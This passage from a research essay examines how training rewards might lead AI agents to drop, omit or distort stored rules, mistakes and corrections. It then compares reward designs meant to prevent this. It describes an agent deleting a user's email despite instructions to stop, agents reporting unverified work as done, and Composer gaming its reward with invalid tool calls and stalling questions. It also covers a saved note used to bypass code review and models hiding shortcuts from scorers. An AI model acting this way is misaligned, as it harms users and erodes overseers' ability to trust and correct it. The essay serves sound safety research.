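The reader's needs only partly protect admissions, because an agent can often record the useful information without the admission. The note "Check the customer table's row count before the next step" gives the reader a sensible precaution but omits that the agent overwrote the table. In related experiments with penalised words, a model that lost reward for writing "ground truth" usually wrote "answer" instead. An agent writing to memory could similarly keep what the reader needs in words that a grader won't penalise. Its note would pass a test of usefulness but no longer tell the user who caused the problem.

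Google's result would therefore carry over only if the scorer saw the notes during training and gave lower scores for admissions in them. The scorer would also have to be worse at finding the misconduct from other evidence, such as the command log, than from the notes. The expected penalty for an admission would have to outweigh its value to the reader, unless the writer found wording that kept the value without the admission. Finally, the starting model would have to vary in how much it admits, or training would have nothing to select, but this condition is probably easy to meet.

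A scorer might affect an agent's notes even if it never reads them. If training punishes admissions in the agent's final report, the agent could learn to leave them out of its notes too. The research note makes this plausible, but the effect could well be weaker on notes than on reasoning, because reasoning comes just before the answer and shapes it directly, whereas an agent may write a note many steps before its report.

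Google's comparison suggests how to test this. One could train two copies of a model on the same tasks with the same penalty for misconduct, but show the scorer only one copy's notes. Both copies would then summarise fixed histories that contain a known mistake. If the copy with exposed notes admitted the mistake less often, the cause would be the scorer's access to the notes rather than a lack of space or attention. A third copy could be penalised only for admissions in its final report, to test whether it also admitted fewer mistakes in its notes.

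Such a test has to count the admissions themselves, since an average grade for the quality of the notes could miss the change that worried Redwood's reviewer. It would also help to know how much each part of the reward contributed to any decline in admissions. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and this method could be applied to the rate at which an agent's notes admit its mistakes.

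## Evidence from real use

Deployed agents provide evidence from settings where users give them real rules and face the consequences when an agent breaks one. But outsiders rarely see what the agent stored, and they almost never know how the developer trained it.

### The inbox incident

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, wrote on X that an agent was deleting her email even though she had told it to confirm before acting. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model use a person's computer and accounts.

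Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes the accompanying screenshot. In it, the agent runs commands to find and trash email, one of them under the comment "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15". Yue sends three messages between 6:01 and 6:03 pm telling it to stop, but it continues. Yue ended the deletions by running to the computer and killing the processes.

The screenshot shows what the agent did, but the explanation is Yue's. She had asked the agent to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and Yue wrote that the agent lost the instruction during compaction.

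This is plausible, since agents in the laboratory version of the incident deleted email only after compaction. But the screenshot doesn't include the summary, so it can't confirm the explanation, and other things may have contributed. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old email from other accounts when Yue added the request, so it may have extended that job to the new inbox. Yue had also deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files beforehand, but she wrote in a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* that she might have missed one and hadn't figured that part out yet.

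A lost instruction also can't explain why the agent carried on after three new messages. Either the model disregarded them or the program didn't pass them on while the model was busy, and neither is a failure of memory.

Afterwards, Yue asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction not to act. Landymore reports in *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* that it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This answer is weak evidence about what the context window contained during the deletions, even though, taken literally, it contradicts Yue's explanation by implying that the rule was in memory all along. Yue's question mentioned the instruction, and a model can agree with a question like that without having any record of the rule.

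The agent added that it had now saved a "hard rule" to show its plan and get approval first. If it did save that rule, it recorded the user's correction and, implicitly, its own mistake, but only after Yue confronted it.

### Instructions in 44 coding sessions

Salle and colleagues come closer to measuring a rate. Besides their ProgramBench runs, they analysed 44 Claude Code sessions from SWE-chat, a dataset of real people's work with coding agents. Each session included at least one compaction.

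Claude Sonnet 5 first read each session up to the compaction and listed the constraints the user had set, quoting the user as evidence. Each constraint had to be explicit, specific enough to follow or break, and still in force. This produced 269 constraints. Given only the list and the next summary, Sonnet then judged whether the summary alone would inform an agent of each constraint, even if the wording differed. In three cases the summary contradicted the constraint, which counted as a loss.

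The summaries lost 19% of the constraints. The table shows the loss for three of the categories and how often agents later broke a constraint, excluding constraints that never became relevant again.

| Kind of constraint | Lost from the next summary | Broken later, if lost | Broken later, if kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature requirement (what to build) | 6.2% | no cases | 10 of 45 |
| Process instruction (how to work) | 35.9% | 4 of 7 | 3 of 19 |
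| Scope exclusion (what to leave alone) | 36.8% | 0 of 6 | 1 of 19 |
| All constraints | 19% | 7 of 24 | 26 of 137 |

The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 3–13% for the 96 feature requirements and 23–52% for the 39 process instructions, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because the constraints come from only 44 sessions and those from the same session share a summary.

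A second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave an overall loss of 24.5%. The two judges agreed on 89% of the constraints, and in most of those cases both marked the constraint as preserved. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.68, where 1 is perfect. In most disagreements, Sonnet marked the constraint as preserved and Sol marked it as lost. Feature requirements again had the lowest loss, and process instructions and scope exclusions again had the two highest, but in reverse order.

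Indifference would produce this pattern, because a missing feature makes the work incomplete, while code can be finished and correct even if the agent ignored a request to pause for review between phases. But the scoring may explain part of the gap. A summary that describes a feature the agent has built also conveys the requirement to build it, so the requirement can survive even if the writer didn't treat it as an instruction. A description of the work usually doesn't show that the agent was told to leave a file alone.

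The categories don't help with steering, because "proceed autonomously" and "pause for review" are both process instructions. Even if someone sorted these thirty-nine instructions by whether they restrict the agent, there would probably be too few to detect a difference unless it was large.

The evidence on harm is also inconclusive. Agents broke 29% of the lost constraints that came up again and 19% of the kept ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). Half of the lost constraints never came up again. The gap is largest for process instructions, but it is based on seven lost ones, and a gap picked out after seeing the results is weaker evidence.

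A constraint missing from the summary may also still reach the agent another way. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code reloads the project's main instruction file and its own saved notes from disk after each compaction. But rules in instruction files for particular folders are lost at compaction and return only when the agent next opens a matching file. The 19% therefore measures what is lost from summaries, and the agent itself may lose less.

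### False reports of finished work

A record can also survive but be wrong. Tamba's *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) documents a case in Claude Code where the system killed commands that timed out, but the summaries recorded their partial output as confirmed results. Later sessions, including sessions with a different model version, relied on those results without checking them.

Vaughan (2026) describes one instance in an account of the study with the same title. The summary recorded two rounds of a job as successful, but the output file contained eleven error messages and no successful entries. Tamba found four instances in 48 hours of work and makes no claim about how common they are.

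These records make the agent's work look better than it was. But the terminal had displayed the lines, and the mistake was treating displayed output as saved output. A search for false successes also misses the opposite error, where a command succeeded but the summary recorded a failure, so it can't show whether the errors are biased toward success.

An outcome reward would usually discourage this kind of distortion, since the next session builds on results that don't exist, but a scorer who read only the summary would reward the distortion.

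Anthropic found similar reports in its own staff's sessions. For the AI research section of its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, the company used Claude to look for clear mistakes in 886 everyday sessions with a nearly final version. In 16 of them, the model reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. In one of these, it told a user that a revenue report was "verified end-to-end" after checking only the code's structure, and the report failed as soon as the user ran it. In another 41 sessions, the model stated an unchecked guess as fact.

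Most of the published examples concern messages to users, but two involve memory. In the first, the model built a screenshot tool that risked interrupting the user's video meeting. Its memory held an intact record of the user's preferred method, but the model didn't check it in time. In the second, the model acted on a note it had saved about avoiding a second review of its code, until a permission check blocked it.

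That note comes closest to steering in these reports, because it led a later session to get around a rule. But it could have arisen without any incentive to weaken oversight, since a model that saves whatever sped up its last task would save such a note too.

Anthropic also tested summaries directly by giving each model the transcript of a coding task with an obvious failure, such as tests that didn't pass, and asking it to summarize the work. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports, from the card's chart, that Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to mention the problem in 65.2% of summaries and Mythos 5 in 4.6%.

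The transcripts came from earlier training runs, and Anthropic chose ones in which the model in training had misled the user in its final summary. So misleading summaries do occur during reinforcement learning at a leading laboratory. The card doesn't report how common they were or whether they earned more reward than honest ones, so it doesn't show that they were learned. Because the transcripts were selected this way, the 65.2% is also a poor estimate of ordinary behaviour. The models were summarising a transcript they had not produced, so the test may miss some of the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found when models judged their own actions.

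In another test from the card, Anthropic gave models problems whose answers were easy to come across in files they weren't supposed to use, then checked whether they disclosed having seen them. When the system prompt described using such information as cheating, every Claude model became less likely to mention it in its final explanation, though nearly all admitted it when asked. The drop in disclosure came from a few words in a prompt, with no further training, so a note that omits misconduct isn't necessarily the result of a penalty during that model's training on memory.

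### A product trained on its users' reactions

Unlike these reports, Cursor's *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) connects a behaviour to a reward, though the behaviour doesn't involve memory. It describes how the company trains its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of real users. Cursor releases a version, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the weights and tests the result. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several new versions in a day.

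By March 2026, when the post appeared, this training had produced two unwanted habits. One was that Composer learned to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor had at first discarded any attempt that contained such a call, so the attempt could not earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting the invalid calls as failures.

The second habit Composer learned was to put off difficult, risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and code it didn't write could not lower its score. Its editing rate fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

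The broken calls resemble notes written for the scorer. They kept likely failures out of the data Cursor used to calculate the reward, much as a slanted note hides a mistake from a grader who reads only notes. The evidence that the reward caused the behaviour is also stronger than in any of the incidents above, because the developers knew what the reward was, watched the behaviour develop and changed the reward in response. They published a chart of the editing rate but no figures for the broken calls.

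Composer's questions show that reward does not always favour acting without asking. Asking first lowered the reward in the inbox example but protected it here, so a writer trained the same way could have gained by keeping a rule to ask first, or by inventing one.

This is still only distant evidence about memory, because both habits are actions in a live conversation and neither changes what a later reader knows. Jackson and colleagues don't discuss stored notes. They describe most interactions as short, with feedback arriving within an hour, so many probably end before any compaction. Composer also learns to write its own summaries, but in the separate training that Cassano and Rush describe.

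If Cursor extended this method to longer tasks, as it plans to, users' reactions could help train the agent to retain their rules. Users will often complain when the agent forgets an instruction, and the complaint could lower the reward. But they can only complain about what they notice, and although they would quickly spot a forgotten formatting instruction, they might not discover a deleted backup for months.

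### From an incident to a cause

Yue's post had close to 10 million views within two weeks (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, *Fortune*). Few people would have read a post about an agent that lost a permission from memory and asked an unnecessary question. Public incidents therefore overrepresent losses that free the agent to act, which are the kind steering predicts. Retelling also exaggerates the incidents. The agent reported that it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails, but a speaker at the Mobile World Congress in March described the whole inbox as deleted.

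Incidents like Yue's would be common even if agents had no incentive to forget, omit or distort what they store. At the SWE-chat rate, if a thousand sessions each reached a compaction with one scope exclusion, about 370 of those exclusions would be lost. Some of the affected sessions would end badly, whatever had caused the losses.

Apparent forgetting may come from the software around a model rather than the model itself. In April 2026, Anthropic traced two months of complaints about Claude Code to three faults in its surrounding software. One was a bug in a change meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session. The bug cleared it on every later turn as well, which made Claude "seem forgetful and repetitive", as quoted in Willison's note on *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026). Users who saw only the conversation could not have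 told this apart from a habit learned in training.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends separating such causes by collecting about a hundred varied records of runs, finding the first error in each, and attributing it to compaction only where the record supports that. This requires the original history, the summary and the version of the summarising instructions used. In Yue's case, the summary alone would show whether the instruction had been kept.

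*Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) replays a real coding session with different compaction methods and compares whether the agent continues in the direction it had chosen. The original compaction lost a decision the agent had made before building anything, and the agent's behaviour changed as a result. Because the history stays the same, this kind of comparison can show the effect of the compaction method. To show the effect of training, it would also have to vary the training of the model that does the compaction.

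A company that retrains a deployed model every few hours could have successive versions summarise the same saved sessions, then check whether later versions leave out more rules, mistakes and corrections. To show that the reward caused any decline, the company would also have to train a copy of the model on the same sessions with a different reward.

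## Reward designs that weaken or strengthen the incentives

The people who train an agent choose its reward, so they can change what it gains by forgetting. A change may remove one incentive to forget but leave another. For example, a small bonus for storing a rule gives the writer a reason to store it, but the writer may still earn more if the reader doesn't know the rule. Most of the designs below come from researchers who wanted agents to remember useful facts, so their effects on how agents store rules, mistakes and corrections largely have to be inferred.

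### Rewards that make forgetting pay

An outcome reward can improve the records an agent needs to succeed, but on its own it gives the agent no incentive to preserve or distort any others. *MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to keep a running summary for a frozen model. In one task, Gemini summarised a scientific paper that arrived in pieces, and the reward depended on how well the frozen model answered questions from the final summary. On questions about details from early in the paper, this training raised the score from 17.4% to 32.2%.

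Their other task was closer to storing users' rules. The summary described a user in a long chat, including their preferences and constraints, and the reward depended on how accurately the last summary matched the user's true state. GPT-4.1 then rated, out of 10, how well a frozen assistant respected those preferences and constraints. The assistant scored 8.74 with no summary. Summaries from an untrained summariser raised the score by 0.01, and those from one trained on the end-of-chat reward lowered it by 0.15. The reward covered the constraints, so indifference to them is unlikely to explain this small fall. Jeong and colleagues suggest that scoring only the last summary leaves omissions and inventions in earlier summaries unpenalised, and that these then mislead the assistant.

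A length penalty gives an agent a reason to delete information that it would otherwise have no reason to either keep or remove. In Mem-α, a higher weight on brevity removed nearly all the examples that the reader needed from memory. Some pressure on length can still help. When *TRUSTMEM* (Yang, Paul and colleagues, 2026) removed a small reward for brevity, its system's average score fell from 66.3 to 61.8.

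A frozen, obedient reader gives the writer an incentive to steer it if following rules lowers reward in some training tasks, though nobody appears to have measured this effect in a trained writer. Trainers could remove the incentive by leaving those tasks out, but the writer would then not encounter a burdensome rule until after release.

Scoring an agent on its own notes, or deducting reward for mistakes it admits in them, encourages it to write whatever scores well. The LinkedIn summariser learned to add claims that influenced its scorer. A penalty that Google applied by accident, and described alongside Gemini 4 Argon, made a model mention fewer of its shortcuts. Neither case involved an agent's stored record of its own mistakes.

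### Penalties for breaches and checks on each change

A path penalty works against both indifference and steering because breaking the rule then lowers the reward. Experiments by Shen and by Li and Shi showed that it worked on agents' actions. In the inbox example, the expected deduction had to exceed about a third of the reward for success for the penalty to work.

A monitor for a memory writer also has to work from the original conversation rather than the agent's own memory. If it looks up the rule in that memory, it can't enforce a rule the writer has dropped, and it may accept a false approval as real. Training with the penalty would then reward the omission that the trainers meant to prevent.

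Checking the memory itself gives faster feedback than waiting for a breach. In TrustMem, a writer goes through a long text in pieces and adds, revises or removes entries after each one. A frozen language model, the verifier, compares each piece with the changes. It scores whether they cover the important new information, preserve valid old entries and contain only supported claims. The combined score v, from 0 to 1, enters the reward for that change:

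reward = correct answers + valid commands + 0.1v + 0.05 × brevity + 0.1 × specific content.

Yang and colleagues also ranked the writer's eight attempts at each change by v and trained the writer to prefer the highest-ranked attempt to the lowest if the gap in v was large enough. The full method scored 66.3 on average. The score fell to 60.3 when they kept the verifier's reward but removed the ranking, and to 58.7 when they removed the verifier's reward. About 8% of the trained writer's changes still left out something important, a rate 40% lower than the best earlier system's.

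All of this concerned facts, such as which century Voltaire belonged to. On a separate benchmark, the writer missed 48.6% of the updates it should have made to facts that had changed. That was the lowest rate among the systems compared, but it suggests the writer may also miss many of users' corrections. The judge that counted errors checked for much the same faults as the verifier, so the writer may partly have learned what such judges accept.

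The weight of 0.1 is probably too small to stop steering. Even if dropping a rule took v from 1 to 0, the writer would lose only 0.1, while the omission gains it 0.305 with the obedient frozen reader. If a verifier took off 0.3 for one missing line, the writer would lose 0.03. That is slightly more than the 0.02 storage penalty, so the check could overcome indifference, but steering would still increase the writer's reward. The ranking might help more, since it places the better-checked version higher even when that version gets less reward, but nobody has tested it against a burdensome rule.

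Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Memory*, give such checks a larger role. Their system, VerMem, has one verifier for each memory operation and another for the finished attempt. Training puts the two resulting scores on a common scale before adding them, and each operation's weight in the update is

operation score + whole-attempt score − violations.

Violations include unjustified deletions and unsupported entries. Suppose half the attempts drop a rule and nothing else affects the operation score. That score then gives +1 for keeping the rule and −1 for dropping it. If the whole-attempt score measured success alone, dropping the rule would gain only about 0.35 from it on average, so the check would outweigh that gain. In practice, other differences between operations would shrink the ±1, perhaps by a lot if few tasks contained a rule.

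When Sun and colleagues compared this full reward with a reward for answers alone, the full reward raised rated memory quality from 0.491 to 0.673 and the score for answers from 0.531 to 0.628. They trained on questions about encyclopedia articles, so again the test covered facts. The design is also better suited to catching deletions than omissions, because the verifier can inspect a deletion. When a rule never enters memory, the verifier can inspect only a decision to do nothing or to store something else. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the verifiers' errors may carry over, and that they have not established how the system handles conflicting memories.

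Any verifier that reads the memory also scores it, so the agent could gain a new incentive to write for the verifier. Giving the verifier the source text limits this danger, because it can check an invented approval against what the user said. This would help less with mistakes that the source doesn't clearly reveal.

### Rewarding what a record preserves

Some designs leave task success out of the writer's reward altogether. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SUMONE*, hide half of an agent's history, in blocks of about 512 tokens, and have a frozen model reconstruct the hidden blocks from the summary and the visible remainder. A judge then measures recall (how much of the original the reconstruction recovers) and precision (how much of the reconstruction is correct). The writer's reward is

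recall + precision − λ × summary length / maximum length,

where λ sets the price of length.

This removes the incentive to steer, because nothing the agent does later can raise the writer's reward. It weakens indifference much less. A 15-token rule in a 32,000-token history is only about 0.05% of what there is to recover. At 90% compression, an average summary token stands for about ten tokens of history, but a rule that is already short stands for little more than itself. However, a model can guess routine text without help, so the reward favours keeping details that it could not guess. A company's own spending limit is one such detail, and in Chen's experiments, losing organisational rules did more damage than losing other kinds of rules.

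Training the summariser raised the share of tasks a coding agent solved from 51% to 59%, compared with 63% when the agent had its full history. On questions about facts that had changed, which come closest to testing corrections, the score rose from 0.24 to 0.43, compared with 0.86 with the full history. The main results cover web search, coding and remembered facts, and don't measure how many rules the summaries keep. The system prompt and task description stay in the context unchanged, so only rules that arrive later depend on the summary.

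Jeong and colleagues argue that if the reward depends only on how well a summary predicts the right answer, a writer can also earn it by inventing plausible text that has no basis in the history. They propose a consistency reward, which uses a trained model to compare the probability of each summary token with and without the previous summary and the latest exchange as context. A claim that this context doesn't support should be no more probable with it than without it, so the claim earns nothing or loses reward.

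In the chats, adding this term reduced the share of summary claims that contradicted the source from 6.48% to 4.27%. In the scientific papers, the share rose from 0.56% to 1.06%, though both figures are low. The term applies to distortions, including false approvals, but not to omissions, because a missing rule has no tokens to score. It might also fail to catch a falsehood that is fairly probable in context, such as "user approved the deletions" after a long discussion of which emails to delete.

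The best schedule removed both extra terms partway through training, so that later updates served only the task. It reached 66.4% on the questions about papers, compared with 57.1% when the terms stayed throughout. But removing the consistency term would bring back the incentive it had counteracted, so a trainer who relied on that term to keep records accurate would have to accept a lower score or find another schedule.

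If trainers know beforehand what an agent should remember, they can directly reward the agent for storing it. For *STAMP*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built simulated phone apps in which an agent has to note a detail, such as a price or a code, before the screenshot showing it leaves the agent's context. An attempt earns 1 for success, plus 0.3 if its notes contain all the required items, 0.15 if they contain only some, and 0 otherwise.

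In the inbox example, a bonus of 0.3 for storing the rule would nearly cancel the 0.305 that omission gains with the reader that never asks by default, and would exceed the 0.185 it gains with the hesitant reader. But if the rule were one of several required items, an agent that dropped it might lose only 0.15, and steering would increase total reward with either reader. The bonus also counts only notes from steps at which the agent should have recorded something, so an agent could store the rule for full credit and add a false approval at another step.

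There is little evidence that the bonus works. Wang and colleagues report that memory accuracy rose from 55.9% to 77.9% over their whole training procedure, but most of that gain came from supervised examples. Reinforcement learning added only the last half percentage point, and the researchers didn't test the memory bonus separately. All the required items were facts, and the method doesn't yet cover lasting user preferences.

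*Learning What to Remember* also uses supervised labels. Its formal objective rewards storing items that a later question needs. It penalizes storage, missing items that were needed, having to fetch them again, and using outdated items. Because an item's value depends on what else is in memory, the paper doesn't train on this reward directly. It uses labels from past conversations to train the writer to predict which items later questions will need. These labels don't depend on what the reader did, so they give the writer no incentive to steer the reader. But a rule counts as needed only if someone labels it that way, and the labels in these experiments came from questions about facts.

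### Matching an agent that saw everything

In *COMEM*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) train a small model to summarise a coding agent's history. They first record what the agent does when it can see its full history. The same agent, now frozen, then acts from the summary and the last few steps. The small model's reward is the similarity between this action and the recorded one.

If the agent with the full history asked before deleting, a summary that leads the reader to delete at once now loses reward. Suppose the similarity is 1 when both ask or both delete and 0 otherwise, and storage is free. Let r be the probability that the recorded agent asked, and let a and b be, as before, the probabilities that the reader asks with and without the rule in memory. Then

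gain from keeping the rule = (a − b)(2r − 1).

When r and a are 0.95 and b is 0, keeping the rule gains the writer 0.855 in reward. The formula doesn't include the chance that the task succeeds, so the writer no longer gains reward when a reader breaks the rule to finish the task.

When r is below a half, the formula's second factor is negative and omitting a rule earns more reward than keeping it. A writer trained on recordings of an agent that usually broke a rule therefore learns to drop that rule. Long histories make such disobedience more likely. In one of the compaction experiments, gpt-oss-120b followed an early rule only 73% of the time with the full history in view. At r = 0.73, the gain from keeping the rule falls to about 0.44. The incentive is also weak for rules that rarely matter. If a rule affects one recorded action in fifty, keeping it raises the reward only on that action,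 and if it affects none, keeping it makes no difference to the reward. Trainers could raise r by discarding recordings in which the agent broke a rule.

The writer can game this reward by telling the reader what to do next instead of what happened. Writing "Ask the user before continuing" would match the recorded action as well as stating the rule would, but the reader wouldn't know that the rule still applied a hundred steps later.

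On 500 real software bugs, a GLM-4.7 agent fixed 62.7% with the trained writer, 58.3% with the same writer untrained and 69.0% with its full history. The published comparison measures success and speed on coding tasks but includes no test of rules. On questions about changed facts, Zhang and colleagues found that CoMem scored 0.61 and SumOne 0.43, although SumOne did better overall. This does little to settle which is safer for corrections, but it gives no sign that matching actions makes a writer keep outdated facts.

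### Honest reports and limits on influence

Three proposals from outside memory research address the incentives more directly. Nobody appears to have tried any of them on a memory writer, so the claims below about memory are inferences.

In OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a report after its answer, listing the instructions that applied and whether it had followed them. The reward for the report depended only on its honesty, and nothing in the report affected the reward for the answer. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved without admitting it in an average of 4.4% of cases. The share of misconduct that went unadmitted was higher, because that average includes cases in which the model behaved well.

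Rewarding an agent for honest reports, separately from its task score, would weaken the incentive to write memories that please the scorer. An agent that overwrote a table could admit it in the report without lowering its task score, and a program could store the report with the agent's notes. The method depends on a judge that can recognise an honest report, because rewarding false reports would train the agent to lie.

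The timing of a confession also matters, because an agent that breaks a rule after compaction has removed it may sincerely report that it broke nothing. Asking for a confession before each compaction would reduce this problem. Confessions do not directly address steering, because the writer can still gain by hiding a rule from the reader and then admit it in a confession that the reader never sees.

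MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) removes the reward for later consequences. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train each step only on its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's judgement of whether the step looks wise in the long run. In one experiment, which resembles a writer and reader, a model must first write about a loan application without revealing a sensitive detail, and then decide on the loan from that text. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to covertly include the detail in the text, and MONA prevented this.

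Applied to memory, this design would reward a summary based on the overseer's approval instead of the final score. If the overseer gave 1 to a summary with the deletion rule and 0.8 to one without it, keeping the rule would earn 0.2 more, even if dropping it would make the task more likely to succeed. SumOne also gives the writer its whole reward at once, but its judge assesses reconstructed text rather than whether the summary is wise.

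Rewarding summaries with an overseer's approval instead of the final score, as MONA does, may make them less useful, because an overseer can't always foresee what a later step will need. In CompactionRL, nearly all the improvement on command-line tasks disappeared when Li and colleagues stopped using the final score to train the summaries, although they didn't replace it with approval. MONA's overseer also has to score the memory by reading it, and an overseer without the full history would approve whatever looks complete.

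Path-specific objectives leave the final outcome in the reward but block one way of influencing it. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022), the designer marks part of the situation as "delicate", meaning that the agent shouldn't use it as a means to an end. Training then counts only the effects of an action on the reward that don't pass through the delicate part. In the earlier diagram M → B → A → U, the delicate node would be B, the reader's belief about whether a rule is in force.

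One could calculate the writer's reward with B held at the value it would have under a faithful record. In that calculation, the obedient reader asks before deleting even if the summary omits the rule, so the gain from omission falls from 0.305 to 0.02, the amount saved on storage. The writer then has no incentive to steer the reader, but it is indifferent to how the summary affects the reader, and the storage saving still gives it a slight reason to drop the rule.

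A practical version would show the reader every rule separately during training. If the trainers stopped doing this at release, the writer would have learned that storing rules is unnecessary, and the reader would no longer receive them separately. Someone also has to decide which beliefs count as delicate. If the list covers beliefs about rules but not beliefs about approvals, the writer can still earn reward by recording a false approval.

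### Taking the choice away from the writer

These rewards are unnecessary for a rule that the writer can't remove. Chen tested this with "constraint pinning", in which the program around the model keeps rules in a separate block, exempts that block from compaction and reinserts it word for word after each summary. Violations after compaction fell from 30% to 0% across all seven models. The block took about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history.

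Agents with pinned rules completed 99% of permitted actions, such as emailing an address inside the company, compared with 90% when the rule was somewhere in the full history, so pinning did not make them too cautious. Violations stayed at 0% when the relevant rule was among 15 others. Putting a rule in the system message had the same effect, because compaction did not alter that message. After compaction, violations of the same rule rose by 50 percentage points when it came from the user, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it was in a tool's output.

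Someone or something has to pick out the rules to pin. Wang and colleagues, who ran the inbox experiment, used a separate small model for this. It reads each user message as it arrives and adds any rule it finds to a list, which the program attaches to the summary. The list kept 90.3% of rules in ordinary chats, 93.7% in tool-using histories and 95.1% in research tasks. With summaries alone, a model asked to choose between a compliant and a non-compliant reply chose the compliant one about 54% of the time, close to chance. With the list attached, it did so 93–96% of the time. Reading the user messages in a 100,000-token history took at most 13 seconds.

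Neither the pinned block nor the extractor is trained on task success, so neither is rewarded for omitting information. Training the extractor on task success would restore that incentive.

Both methods handle outdated rules poorly. The extractor's list contains everything extracted so far, so a withdrawn rule stays on it unless something else removes it. Letting the conversation overrule a pinned rule can lead agents to drop a rule that still applies. In Chen's tests, a false message that the policy had changed led agents to break the pinned rule in 17% of runs. A warning that nothing in the conversation could override the rule reduced this only to 10%. Chen concludes that genuine policy changes need a trusted channel outside the conversation.

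The list can also be incomplete. The extractor missed 5–10% of explicit rules, and it can't find rules in policy files or tool output because it reads only user messages. Pinning requires a quotable rule, so it excludes limits that a user only implies.

Keeping a rule in memory doesn't guarantee that the agent obeys it, as the inbox experiment with the restated instruction showed. A writer that can't remove the rule may still add a false approval next to it, and a co-trained reader may learn to ignore the pinned block. Pinning therefore suits a frozen reader better than a co-trained one, which would also need a path penalty.

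A list of rules leaves out mistakes and corrections. An extractor that works properly will skip "Your own change broke the test" because it is not a standing instruction. Keeping every user message word for word would preserve corrections as well as rules. This would often take little space for agents, since the tool-using histories averaged only nine user messages per 100,000 tokens, compared with 257 in the chats. But it would miss any of the agent's mistakes that the user hadn't noticed. A program can keep a permanent log of commands, which would show that the agent overwrote the customer table, but someone would still have to recognise that as an error.

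### The designs compared

In the table, "stronger" and "weaker" describe the effect on the incentive, and a dash means no direct effect. Brackets show what researchers tested, and "untested" marks an inference.

| Design | Indifference | Steering | Writing for the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward alone | Stronger (untested on burdensome rules) | Depends on the reader | — |
| Length penalty | Stronger (facts) | — | — |
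| Frozen, obedient reader where obedience costs reward | — | Stronger (untested) | — |
| Scoring an agent by its own notes | — | — | Stronger (summaries about other people) |
| Punishing recorded mistakes | — | — | Stronger (written reasoning, not memory) |
| Path penalty | Weaker (actions, not memory) | Weaker if large enough (untested) | Stronger if the monitor relies on the notes (untested) |
| Checking each memory change | Weaker (facts) | Weaker if the weight is large enough (untested) | Weaker only if the verifier sees the source (untested) |
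| Recovering masked history | Slightly weaker (facts and task success) | Removed (untested) | — |
| Consistency with the history | — | Weaker for false records (chats; opposite result for papers) | Weaker for false records (untested) |
| Required memory items | Weaker for listed items (facts, bonus not isolated) | Weaker if the bonus exceeds the gain (untested) | — |
| Matching full-history actions | Weaker where a rule affects those actions (untested) | Weaker if the recorded agent obeyed (untested) | — |
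| Confessions | — | — | Weaker (reports on answers, not memory) |
| MONA | Depends on the overseer (untested) | Removed (other two-step tasks) | Stronger if the overseer lacks the history (untested) |
| Path-specific objectives | — | Removed for the beliefs they cover (theory only) | — |
| Pinned rules | Bypassed (rules, untrained writers) | Omission has no effect; false approvals remain (untested) | — |
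| Separate rule extractor | Bypassed for the rules it finds (rules, untrained writers) | As for pinned rules (untested) | — |
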